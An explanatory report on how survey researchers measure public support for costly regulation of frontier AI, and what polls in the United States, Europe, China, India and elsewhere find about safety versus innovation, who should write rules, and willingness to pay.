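# Public support for costly national regulation of frontier AI in different countries

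## What does costly regulation of frontier AI mean, and how is support for it measured?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and people in many other countries use them to write software, look up medical questions or draft letters. National regulation means the rules one government sets for building, releasing and using these models in its jurisdiction. Such regulation is costly when it makes the public give up money, economic growth, useful products, or the country's place in technological competition.

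Surveys in many countries find that most people want their governments to regulate AI. But many of the questions mention no cost, and someone who favours regulation when it is free may feel differently if it costs 180 dollars a year. To measure support for costly regulation, researchers have to decide which cost to ask about and word the question so that it does not push people towards an answer.

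### The rules and who pays for them

Pre-release testing rules require a developer to check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before customers can use it. Licensing also requires the developer to get a permit. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a poll on such a scheme, in which a government board would have to certify before release that the company had properly accounted for extreme risks. In an audit, outsiders inspect a company's records, security and safety practices, and audits can continue for as long as the model is in use. Training limits cap an input to training, usually computing power. A pause stops work on more capable models for a fixed period or until some condition is met.

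Pollsters often combine several of these in one answer option. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an American poll by the AI Policy Institute, a policy group with a stake in the result, used "mandatory standards" to mean requiring companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, and "ban" to mean barring any system more powerful than today's. A respondent who picks standards may be thinking of a light audit or of a licence that takes a year to get, and these would differ greatly in cost.

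Public spending is the easiest cost to describe. A regulator needs laboratories, computing time, lawyers and staff who understand the models. Either taxpayers pay for these, or the money is taken from other programmes and the people who rely on them lose out. No one knows how large the sum should be, but one economic estimate is very high. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* argues that the United States could justify investing 5 percent of its GDP every year in reducing catastrophic risk.

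Products may also become more expensive or arrive later. A company that must test, document and wait for approval will pass some of the expense on to its customers and leave the rest to its shareholders. People also go without the product during the wait, which matters more for a medical tool than for a better image generator. In a country with no frontier developer, delay may be the main drawback people notice, since a strict national rule could lead a foreign company to release its model there months late or never.

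Lost growth is harder to see because nobody is billed for it. If AI raises productivity, slowing it means lower wages, profits and tax revenue than the country would otherwise have had. The loss spreads thinly over almost everyone, including people too young to work, although some workers would benefit because slower adoption keeps their jobs in place for longer. Such losses can still be large. The same economic estimate puts the reduction in economic activity from the American response to COVID-19 at about 4 percent of GDP.

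The main cost raised in the American debate is losing ground to rival countries. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who say that regulation risks the country's technological lead. The whole country would bear this cost, through lost markets and perhaps weaker armed forces. It matters more for the United States and China than for countries with no contender in the race. It also depends more on what other countries do than any other cost on the list, and would mostly disappear if rivals adopted the same rules.

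These costs overlap. A question about "slower progress" covers delayed products and lost growth, and respondents may well take it to include falling behind China. Only taxes and higher prices convert easily into dollars per household, which is one reason economists who estimate the value of public goods like to ask about a charge to the household.

### Why leave the bill to others?

A lower risk of catastrophe is a collective good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. If mandatory testing prevents a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen, it protects people who opposed the testing as much as those who campaigned for it. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving the cost to others.

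In a hypothetical country with 50 million adults, a safety regime costs 9 billion dollars a year, or 180 dollars per adult. If contributions are voluntary, an adult who doesn't contribute is 180 dollars better off, and the regime loses one fifty-millionth of its budget, too little to change anyone's risk, including hers. Every other adult has the same incentive, so the regime might well run out of money even if every adult valued it at more than 180 dollars.

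Within a country, a tax law prevents free-riding by making everyone pay. A person can therefore consistently refuse to donate 180 dollars but vote for a law that takes 180 dollars from each adult, because the law could fund the whole regulatory regime while a single donation would fund almost none of it. Surveys about donations and surveys about taxes thus measure different things, and a tax is the closer match to national regulation.

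No international tax authority can make countries share the cost of AI safety. A country that adopts unilateral regulation, meaning regulation that goes ahead whether or not other countries do the same, bears the cost of safety that also benefits people abroad. How much the country itself benefits depends on how much of the danger its rules can reach. Some people will contribute only if others do, an attitude researchers call conditional cooperation.

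Support for AI rules is harder to measure when the rules protect the individual user as well as the wider public. For example, a test that catches bad medical advice helps the person who asked for the advice. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) examined a similar problem in road safety in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*. They asked a representative sample of Swedes how much they would pay for eight measures to protect vulnerable road users, and compared versions that presented the measures as public goods with versions that presented them as private ones. The question in their title also applies to AI, since a sum that someone offers for mandatory testing might reflect the value they place on lower risk, a liking for tests, or irritation with technology companies.

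### Attachment to the nation and to humanity

Support may depend on people's loyalties as well as on money, because other countries share the benefits of regulation and the regulating country loses some of its standing.

National identity is how strongly a person feels that they belong to their country and that belonging matters to them. National narcissism is a belief in the nation's greatness that depends on recognition by others. Researchers measure the two separately because a person can feel strongly Portuguese without caring whether foreigners admire Portugal. A threat to the country's rank in a technological race might matter a lot to people with one of these traits and hardly at all to people with the other.

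Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that the interests of people everywhere count as much as those of one's compatriots, or more. It is easy to confuse with internationalism, which is support for solving problems jointly with other countries even at some loss of national sovereignty, but a person can hold either view without the other. Someone who cares only about compatriots can be a strong internationalist because she thinks a treaty protects them best. A cosmopolitan might want her country to regulate alone now rather than wait for a treaty.

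Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured internationalism with a single item. Respondents said how far they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. The item is short and fits the definition closely, but it does not distinguish people who disagree because they dislike the cooperation from those who dislike only the loss of sovereignty. It also does not measure whether respondents count foreigners' interests equally.

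### Questions without a price

The simplest way to measure support is to ask people how much they agree with a statement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Researchers average the answers or report the share above the midpoint. Such questions are cheap and easy to repeat, which makes them good for tracking opinion over the years. But respondents don't have to weigh regulation against anything else, so people who would sacrifice a great deal for it can give the same answer as people who would sacrifice nothing.

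It also invites agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about whether language models share this habit, cites the survey researcher Krosnick's estimate that the effect in people is around 10 percent. One explanation is that respondents do not like to contradict the apparent authority behind the questionnaire. The AI Policy Institute found 82 to 86 percent agreement with three statements about keeping AI under human control. Subtracting ten points would still leave large majorities for all three, but it would reduce a result of 55 percent to less than half.

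Researchers usually check for agreement bias by reversing the wording of a statement. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a series of American surveys that included statements both supporting and opposing government regulation that slows down AI development, although the researchers did not vary wordings systematically because they wanted to keep the survey short. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, includes a reversed item from an October 2022 survey across many countries, in which 71 percent disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Agreement bias would have pushed respondents towards agreeing with that statement, so it cannot explain the majority who disagreed.

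In a forced choice, people pick between two policies, sometimes with a "not sure" option. This is closer to politics, where regulation competes with alternatives. The AI Policy Institute put several such pairs to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) includes the "not sure" shares.

| Pair offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
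| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban is 21 percent or 63 percent, depending on the alternative, so reporting either figure alone would mislead. The same poll allows a cleaner comparison on local data centres, because the wording of the ban was identical in both cases. The ban was chosen by 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, and by 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

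The descriptions of the options also affect the results. The standards option in this poll mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility on users. Different descriptions could surely have produced a smaller majority. Still, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across the eight wordings that the Institute tried. Majority support therefore looks fairly solid, at least when the question doesn't mention costs, but its size depends on the wording.

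It is hard to predict which changes in wording will affect answers. Dreksler and colleagues note in their review that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers, as can different time horizons, such as five years in one survey question about automation and a lifetime in another. But when the Centre for the Governance of AI asked Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management, in a 2018 survey experiment reported in 2019, the choice of term made no difference. Information given before a question can also change answers. In the experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive message lowered support for regulation. The standard precaution is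 to give different versions to random groups and compare the answers.

*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of survey use in AI research, warns that setting benefits against risks in a survey suggests to respondents that these are the only two things to weigh. This warning is also relevant to questions about cost. Respondents may think, for instance, that safer AI would also sell better, and a forced choice between safety and growth doesn't let them say so.

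### Conjoint experiments and marginal means

In a conjoint experiment, respondents must choose between packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in seven countries. Each respondent saw a table with two proposals side by side. The rows included the purpose of the regulation (people's safety or technological innovation), who writes it (government authorities or technology firms), and its level (national or international). The respondent chose one proposal, rated both on a 7-point scale, and repeated this for nine pairs in all. Because features are combined at random, a feature that appears more often in chosen proposals than in rejected ones must itself be attracting choices.

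The usual summary is the marginal mean, the share of times that people chose packages with a given feature. People choose one package from each pair, so a feature that doesn't affect their choices has a marginal mean of 50 percent. A feature with a higher marginal mean makes people more likely to choose a package, and one with a lower marginal mean makes them less likely to.

The marginal mean understates how strongly people prefer one feature over another, because the two packages in a pair often share a feature. In the seven-country design, each feature matched about 43 percent of the time. In those pairs, one of the two packages is chosen whatever people think of the shared feature, so the average for that feature is exactly 50 percent. Suppose, for example, that packages aimed at safety have a marginal mean of 56 percent. If h is the percentage choosing safety in pairs where only one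 package aimed at it, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × h = 56, which gives h of about 60.5 percent.

A marginal mean above 50 percent also does not show that respondents approve, because someone who strongly dislikes both packages still has to choose one. This is why the separate rating is useful.

Conjoint studies can also mislead when they are used to compare countries. Many report how much a feature raises or lowers a package's chance of being chosen relative to a baseline feature, which the researcher picks arbitrarily. Suppose people in country A choose packages with no rule 40 percent of the time, packages with audits 60 percent and packages with licensing 50 percent, while people in country B choose all three 50 percent of the time. With "no rule" as the baseline, licensing gains 10 points in A and makes no difference in B, so A looks more supportive of licensing. With audits as the baseline,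 licensing loses 10 points in A and makes no difference in B, so A looks less supportive, even though both publics chose licensing packages half the time. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) found this error in published work and recommends comparing groups by marginal means, such as the percentages in this example, because they don't depend on a baseline.

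The packages in the seven-country experiment don't include a cost. They present "innovation" as a purpose of regulation, and respondents who choose safety don't have to give up anything specific. An earlier conjoint study, Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology*, came closer to addressing cost. Ehret asked people in Germany, the United Kingdom and elsewhere to judge AI policies to learn whether economic consequences change the demand for restrictions.

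### Questions with a price

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a stated benefit. For goods like bread, purchases provide some evidence of it. There is no market for a lower risk of catastrophe, so economists ask people how much they would give up for it.

The older method is contingent valuation, in which researchers describe a good, explain how people would pay for it, and give an amount. In the referendum format, each respondent says yes or no to one amount, and the amount varies between respondents. The share who say yes should fall as the amount rises, and the amount at which half say yes is the median willingness to pay. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016) used contingent valuation for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Like AI safety, the collider is a publicly funded good without a market price.

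*Conservation or deterioration in heritage sites?* (2019), which values the preservation of historic sites, traces the referendum format to economists' efforts to reduce the free-rider problem. When respondents vote on a measure that would bind everybody to pay, they cannot plan to enjoy the good at other people's expense. The method's weakness is that it values only the whole package. If people would pay 15 dollars a month for a regime of testing, audits and licensing, the result doesn't show which parts they value.

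A choice experiment with a price solves this by adding a row to the conjoint table, for example a monthly charge per household. From many choices the researcher estimates a coefficient for each feature, which expresses how much that feature adds to a package's attractiveness, and a coefficient for the price, which should be negative. Attractiveness has no natural unit, but the price coefficient converts it into money. Mandatory testing adds its coefficient to the package's score, and each dollar takes some away. The person is indifferent at the charge where the two cancel, so

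willingness to pay = − (coefficient of the feature ÷ coefficient of the price).

Suppose, as an invented example, that mandatory testing has a coefficient of 0.60 and the monthly price has a coefficient of −0.04 per dollar. Willingness to pay for mandatory testing is then −(0.60 ÷ −0.04), or 15 dollars a month.

The logit model, the standard model behind such estimates, also turns scores into predicted choices. Suppose two packages differ only in that one has testing and a charge, and V is that package's score minus the other's. The share choosing the package with testing is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V)). If testing is free, V is 0.60 and the share is about 65 percent. At 10 dollars, V falls to 0.20 and the share to 55 percent. At 15 dollars, V is zero and the split is even, and at 25 dollars only about 40 percent still choose testing. Support for regulation in this imaginary country therefore depends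 on the charge, and a poll that mentions no price captures only the highest level of support.

The formula divides by the price coefficient, so the estimate depends on how seriously respondents take the price. If they half ignored the charge because they did not expect to pay it, the coefficient might be −0.01, and the same preference for testing would produce an estimate of 60 dollars a month. The average also doesn't show how much respondents differ. An average of 15 dollars could mean that nearly everyone would pay about 15, or it could mean a politically different situation in which half the country would pay 30 and the other half nothing.

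Economists can also estimate how much to spend on reducing AI risk without surveying opinion about AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value of roughly 10 million dollars that American policymakers place on an existing life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 1 percent of that, or 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify the 5 percent of GDP a year mentioned earlier. The calculation estimates what people ought to be prepared to pay if policymakers have valued their lives correctly, and is not evidence that the public would vote for the tax.

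### What people say and what they pay

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay in a survey and what they pay when the cost is real. More broadly, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something does not translate directly into how they act.

For private goods, researchers can use real payments. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI assistants, asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. The researchers then picked one model at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing it could subscribe at cost, and those who had bid less could not subscribe. Someone who bid 5 dollars for a service costing 4 would pay 4. Because the bid did not affect the price, participants did best to bid the most they would really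 pay.

Researchers measure the bias by comparing stated and real payments for the same good. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) covers 462 such comparisons from 87 studies. In the median comparison, the stated sum was 1.41 times the real one. The mean was 2.11 because a minority of comparisons showed huge exaggeration. For public goods, a tenth of the ratios exceeded 4.02. The medians for public and private goods were almost the same, at 1.39 and 1.41.

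Other reviews disagree about the size of the bias. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pooled comparisons from 50 papers and found a much larger average ratio, while Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average bias of only 21 percent for things people buy in shops.

| Review | Comparisons | Stated payment divided by real payment |
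|---|---|---|
| Atozou and colleagues | All 462 | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 171 with a remedy for the bias | Mean 1.42, median 1.08 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 291 without a remedy | Mean 2.52, median 1.58 |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 159 | Average about 3.2 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | Consumer goods only | Average about 1.21 |

Most of the remedies add only a few lines to the questionnaire. Researchers can warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay ("cheap talk") or tell them that their answers may influence a real decision (a consequentiality script). They can also remind respondents that money spent on this good can't be spent on anything else (a budget reminder), or that they are free to choose neither package (an opt-out reminder). Some researchers have respondents take an oath to answer honestly. In a certainty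 follow-up, researchers ask people how sure they are of their yes answers and discount the doubtful ones. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviewed the evidence on these methods, judged them effective overall, and recommended that every choice experiment use at least one.

In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) covered 131 studies and found that cheap talk, consequentiality scripts and certainty follow-ups all reduce hypothetical bias. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) found that cheap talk works better for public goods, and better still alongside a budget reminder. This is encouraging for surveys about AI regulation in particular.

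It is less clear whether choice experiments reduce the bias. In Penn and Hu's 2018 review, they are associated with a smaller bias. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a value from choices and include conjoint designs, overstate real payments more than direct questions do. Their evidence comes from consumer goods, which a safety levy is not, so Penn and Hu's broader review is probably the better guide for AI, though researchers can't rely on a choice experiment to remove the bias.

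For the invented country, the median ratio for public goods would cut 15 dollars a month to about 11, and the mean ratio for studies without a remedy would cut it to about 6. That range may be too narrow, since nearly half the comparisons collected by Atozou and colleagues come from laboratories and a similar share from student samples. The comparisons also cover only goods for which somebody could collect real money. A researcher cannot sell one person a national testing regime, so any correction for AI regulation has to come from goods that may not resemble it much.

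## How far do people in different countries want AI regulated?

When pollsters don't mention a cost, people in most of the countries they have covered lean towards regulating AI. In the most detailed comparison, Lundgren and Tallberg used the survey company Dynata to question 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a 7-point scale, and the average was 5.28, slightly above "somewhat agree". India was the only country where the average was below "somewhat agree".

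Respondents then compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about benefits and risks, for example that AI at work could raise productivity but also replace many jobs.

The table shows each country's average agreement and the gaps from the choices. A gap is how much more often, in percentage points, people chose proposals with the named feature than proposals with its alternative. A negative number means they preferred the alternative, and "ns" means the gap is too small to distinguish from zero at the 5 percent level.

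| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 (ns) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 (ns) | 1.6 (ns) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 (ns) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
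| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (ns) |
| All seven | 5.28 | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

### Safety or innovation

The purpose of the regulation mattered about four times as much as who wrote it or whether it was national. When only one of two proposals aimed at safety, people chose that one about 61 percent of the time overall, nearly 70 percent in the United Kingdom and 51 percent in China.

China's slight preference for safety could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg describe India's preference as modest, but it is not significant at the 5 percent level either. Both become significant without the survey weights, which correct for underrepresented groups, but they remain far smaller than the British and German preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that economic growth matters more to people in less developed countries. Chinese respondents were also the most likely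 to see AI as an opportunity, and people who do care less about safety. Seven countries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Chinese respondents agree most strongly that AI requires regulation, but they also have the weakest preference for safety. People in different countries may therefore mean different things by "regulation". A Chinese respondent who agrees may want the state to steer the industry, while a British one may want the state to restrain it.

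### Governments, companies and other countries

People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules written by government authorities to rules written by technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms' rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards firms on questions about the workplace, but not on questions about policing and warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg think people turn to private rules where the state is poorly equipped to govern a complicated technology.

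A larger survey supports this explanation for Brazil but not for South Africa. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Only 36 percent of Brazilians had at least some trust, compared with 64 percent of South Africans. In India the figure was 89 percent, the highest of the 25 countries, yet Indians in the seven-country experiment didn't favour government over firms, perhaps because they trust both. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government and trust in technology companies tend to go together, and that people in India and South Africa clearly trusted the companies more.

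Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was about 70 percent in Germany and the Netherlands but only 22 percent in Greece, and Americans were split, with 44 percent trusting their country and 47 percent not. A Brookings overview of public opinion concludes that people trust neither companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own, which fits the United States but not Germany or the Netherlands.

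Pew asked whether people trust their country to regulate AI, not whether they want it regulated, so its figures can't be counted as evidence of demand for regulation. Someone may trust the government because they think AI needs little supervision. In 19 of the countries surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it.

Pew also found that a median of 53 percent trust the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. People in much of Europe distrust the United States and China, the two governments with the most direct power over frontier developers. In Germany, for example, 33 percent trust the United States to regulate AI and 23 percent trust China. In Nigeria, by contrast, 79 percent trust each country.

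In the seven-country experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international AI rules to national ones. People in China preferred national rules, especially for warfare, and Americans had no clear preference.

American voters are divided by party on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 percent wanted it to coordinate and 49 percent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence.

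Opinion on who should regulate also varies with what AI is used for, as these gaps for the seven countries together show.

| Use of AI | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 (ns) | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The preference for safety hardly changes. People are most in favour of international rules for weapons, where one country's decisions plainly affect others.

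### How strong are these preferences?

Most people seem to have mild preferences among types of regulation. On a scale where 4 means "neither support nor oppose", Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply a rating of about 4.8 for the most popular combination, international safety rules written by governments. The least popular, national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, would get about 4.5.

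Lundgren and Tallberg infer that people support regulation whatever its design, because even unpopular proposals scored above 4 on a 7-point scale. But many respondents may have had no strong feelings and given every proposal a mildly favorable rating out of politeness. Unless strong support and strong opposition cancelled each other out, a gap of a third of a point suggests that a fairly small cost could change some people's minds.

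People chose the first-listed proposal 55.8 percent of the time regardless of its content, which is almost as large an advantage as safety had. This suggests that many people chose without thinking hard, but it doesn't distort the estimates, because safety appeared equally often in both positions. The preference for government over firms was also about 4 points stronger in the second set of questions than in the first, so some respondents were apparently still making up their minds.

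### Which people want regulation most?

Older, better-educated and richer people agree more strongly that AI requires regulation. With other characteristics held constant, people aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher on the 7-point scale than people under 35. The gap was 0.66 points between people with high and low education, and 0.62 points between people with high and low incomes. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear association with gender, occupation, political ideology, trust in government or trust in technology firms.

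People who see AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who see it as an opportunity. People who see it as neither scored lowest. Many of them have probably given AI little thought and have no firm view on regulating it. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions, such as which of four companies is known for developing AI, scored 0.26 points higher than the rest. Together, these characteristics, including the respondent's country, explain only about 15 percent of the variation in answers.

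The same characteristics affect China's position at the top of the table. Only 11 percent of Chinese respondents were classed as low-income, compared with 54 percent of British ones. When Lundgren and Tallberg hold income and the other characteristics constant, China falls 0.30 points below the United Kingdom.

The preference for safety in AI regulation is stronger among people who think AI is risky, find its consequences unpredictable, or expect it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology makes little difference. Internationalists prefer international rules, while people who put national sovereignty first have almost no preference between international and national ones.

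Internationalism also correlates more strongly with general support for regulation (0.23) than perceived risk does (0.11). Some of that may be agreement bias, since both questions ask people how far they agree with a statement.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger.

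This could partly reflect where the elite respondents live. About 48 percent of Indian and 35 percent of Chinese respondents had a high income by their own country's standards, compared with about 13 percent in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in India and China also had the weakest preference for safety, and those in China had the strongest preference for government. Comparing elite and other respondents within each country would be more convincing.

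### When regulation slows AI down

Most people in seven European countries want AI regulated even if that slows its development. In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain to choose between two statements. One said it was more important for governments to put effective regulations in place, "even if this slows down the development of AI". The other said it was more important that AI could develop freely, even if that left the industry less regulated. Depending on the country, 55 to 73 percent chose regulation and 11 to 20 percent chose free development. The question did not say how much regulation would slow development.

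Support for regulation was highest in Spain, at 73 percent (Euronews, 2025). Spaniards are also unusually positive about AI. English, Posthofen and colleagues at YouGov report that 37 percent of them feel positive about it and 20 percent negative. So people can like AI and still want it regulated. English and colleagues also asked the question in a larger study of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and found majority support for regulation in every country.

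In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025), 59 percent of 1,001 German adults chose regulation, 19 percent chose free development and 22 percent didn't know. Women chose regulation slightly less often than men (56 percent against 62), but only because 30 percent of women were undecided. Among people with an opinion, about 81 percent of women and 72 percent of men favoured regulation. Voters for the far-right AfD chose regulation less often than Green voters, but 52 percent of them still chose it, while 18 percent chose free development.

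YouGov's question is a stricter test of support than asking whether AI needs regulation. But "slows down" could mean a delay of a month or a decade, and respondents who dislike AI may welcome slower development. The answers therefore don't show how many people would give up something they want for regulation.

### Can the samples be compared?

Differences between countries may come from the samples as well as from opinion. India is the clearest example. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, and only 14 percent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, while 32 percent had heard a little, 35 percent had heard nothing, and the rest didn't answer. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited Indians through online panels, and 58 percent of their sample had high education and 5 percent had low education. The average of 4.77 for India therefore mostly reflects the views of educated people who take online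 surveys.

Survey companies try to correct for underrepresented groups by giving each of their members more weight. Weights in the Indian sample ranged from 0.28 to 17.36, so one person could count 62 times as much as another. Only about 107 respondents in India and fewer than 80 in South Africa had low education.

Uneven weights make the results less precise. A common approximation divides the number of respondents by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights (when their average is 1). For India this gives

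2,060 ÷ (1 + 2.39²) ≈ 307.

The Indian averages are therefore about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 307 people. The equivalent sample size is 306 for South Africa, 444 for the United Kingdom and about 1,925 for China, where the weights are much more even. India's low precision is one reason why a 3-point preference for safety there isn't statistically significant while a 2.8-point preference for government in the United States is.

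The Chinese weights are more even partly because 15 percent of the Chinese sample had low education. Weighting can't fully correct the sample in any country, because the less-educated panel members who are given more weight may differ from less-educated people who never go online.

Careless answers may explain part of India's low support and weak interest in safety, because people who answer at random pull an average towards the middle of the scale and hide any preference in the choices. In one question, Dynata told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". In India 53 percent failed this test, compared with 31 percent in China and 29 percent in South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the analysis with only the people who passed, and found slightly stronger preferences but the same overall pattern. Carelessness can't explain China's weak preference for safety, since Chinese respondents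 did better on the test than most.

Finally, people in different countries use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how they tend to answer surveys. China's narrow lead over the United Kingdom in agreement that AI needs regulation is therefore nearly meaningless. Asking people to choose between two proposals avoids this problem, but people in an authoritarian country may still hesitate to tell a survey company that they would prefer firms to write the rules instead of the government.

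### Do the answers apply to frontier AI?

Most of these questions were not about frontier AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's introduction gave self-driving cars, medical data and factory automation as examples of AI, and the choices concerned the workplace, policing and warfare. Someone who wants limits on police use of facial recognition may have no view on whether a new model should be tested for its ability to help make a pathogen.

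Some evidence suggests that most people do not have catastrophe in mind when they think about regulating AI. In summer 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. On average, 13 percent picked robots or AI, 14 percent picked the bees dying out, and 61 percent picked nuclear war, according to English and colleagues.

For *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), the research programme AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025. It asked them to choose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect, and people in every country chose human rights most often. National security came second in Denmark and the Netherlands, and economic well-being came second in the other four countries.

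AlgoSoc's respondents disagreed that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. They also agreed that only high-risk systems should be regulated. Frontier models could count as high-risk, but the answers don't show whether respondents see them that way.

The AI Policy Institute asked Americans about eight descriptions of federal oversight. National-security testing of the most capable models got the lowest support, at 59 percent. Americans therefore seem to want frontier AI regulated too, although perhaps less strongly than the broader figures suggest.

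### Are governments out of step with their citizens?

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that public preferences and government policies are "systematically misaligned". They consider the European Union's approach closest to what people want and the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation, furthest away. In their view, China's approach matches public opinion on government authority, but not on national rules and not fully on the purpose of regulation.

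This judgement is misleading for China because it compares Chinese policy with the average of seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and had no clear preference between safety and innovation, so their government's approach suits them fairly well. The average also gives each country about the same weight, regardless of population. China and India have roughly 1.4 billion people each, and weighting the countries by population would shrink the preference for safety from 12.5 points to about 5.

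The case is stronger for the United States. Americans preferred safety to innovation by 17 points and government to firms by 3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41 percent of Americans think federal regulation of AI will not go far enough, while 27 percent think it will go too far. Many of the rest were unsure. However, Americans are evenly divided on international cooperation, so American policy on it isn't at odds with public opinion.

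Germany is the only EU member in the seven-country experiment, so the European comparison needs other evidence. AlgoSoc argues that the European Commission has moved away from what the public wants. The Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan mentions innovation 62 times, and the Commission announced that it would drop a directive giving people legal rights against harmful AI. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025), a survey of 3,010 adults in ten European countries, found that only 22 percent saw competitiveness as Europe's top technological goal. Given this result and the majorities YouGov found, a looser European policy would probably be unpopular if people noticed it.

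AlgoSoc claims that citizens are increasingly frustrated at watching the AI race without any power over it, but a single survey in April 2025 can't show that frustration is growing.

Even where governments and majorities disagree, an official who favours innovation could accept all these figures and still expect voters to change their minds once they faced the costs of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had read that AI might bring productivity and economic growth, so they knew roughly what was at stake, but none of the proposals stated a cost.

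## What happens to support when the question names a cost?

Slower progress seems to be the downside of regulation that people mind least. Support for caution is lower when a question mentions the benefits people would miss or the countries that would get ahead, but the comparison is rough because pollsters have worded these questions very differently.

### Slower progress

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey that asked Americans whether the government should "maintain" its rules on data security and AI safety, even if that meant slower AI development, or develop AI as fast as it can, even if that meant reducing the rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9 percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats chose the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of independents.

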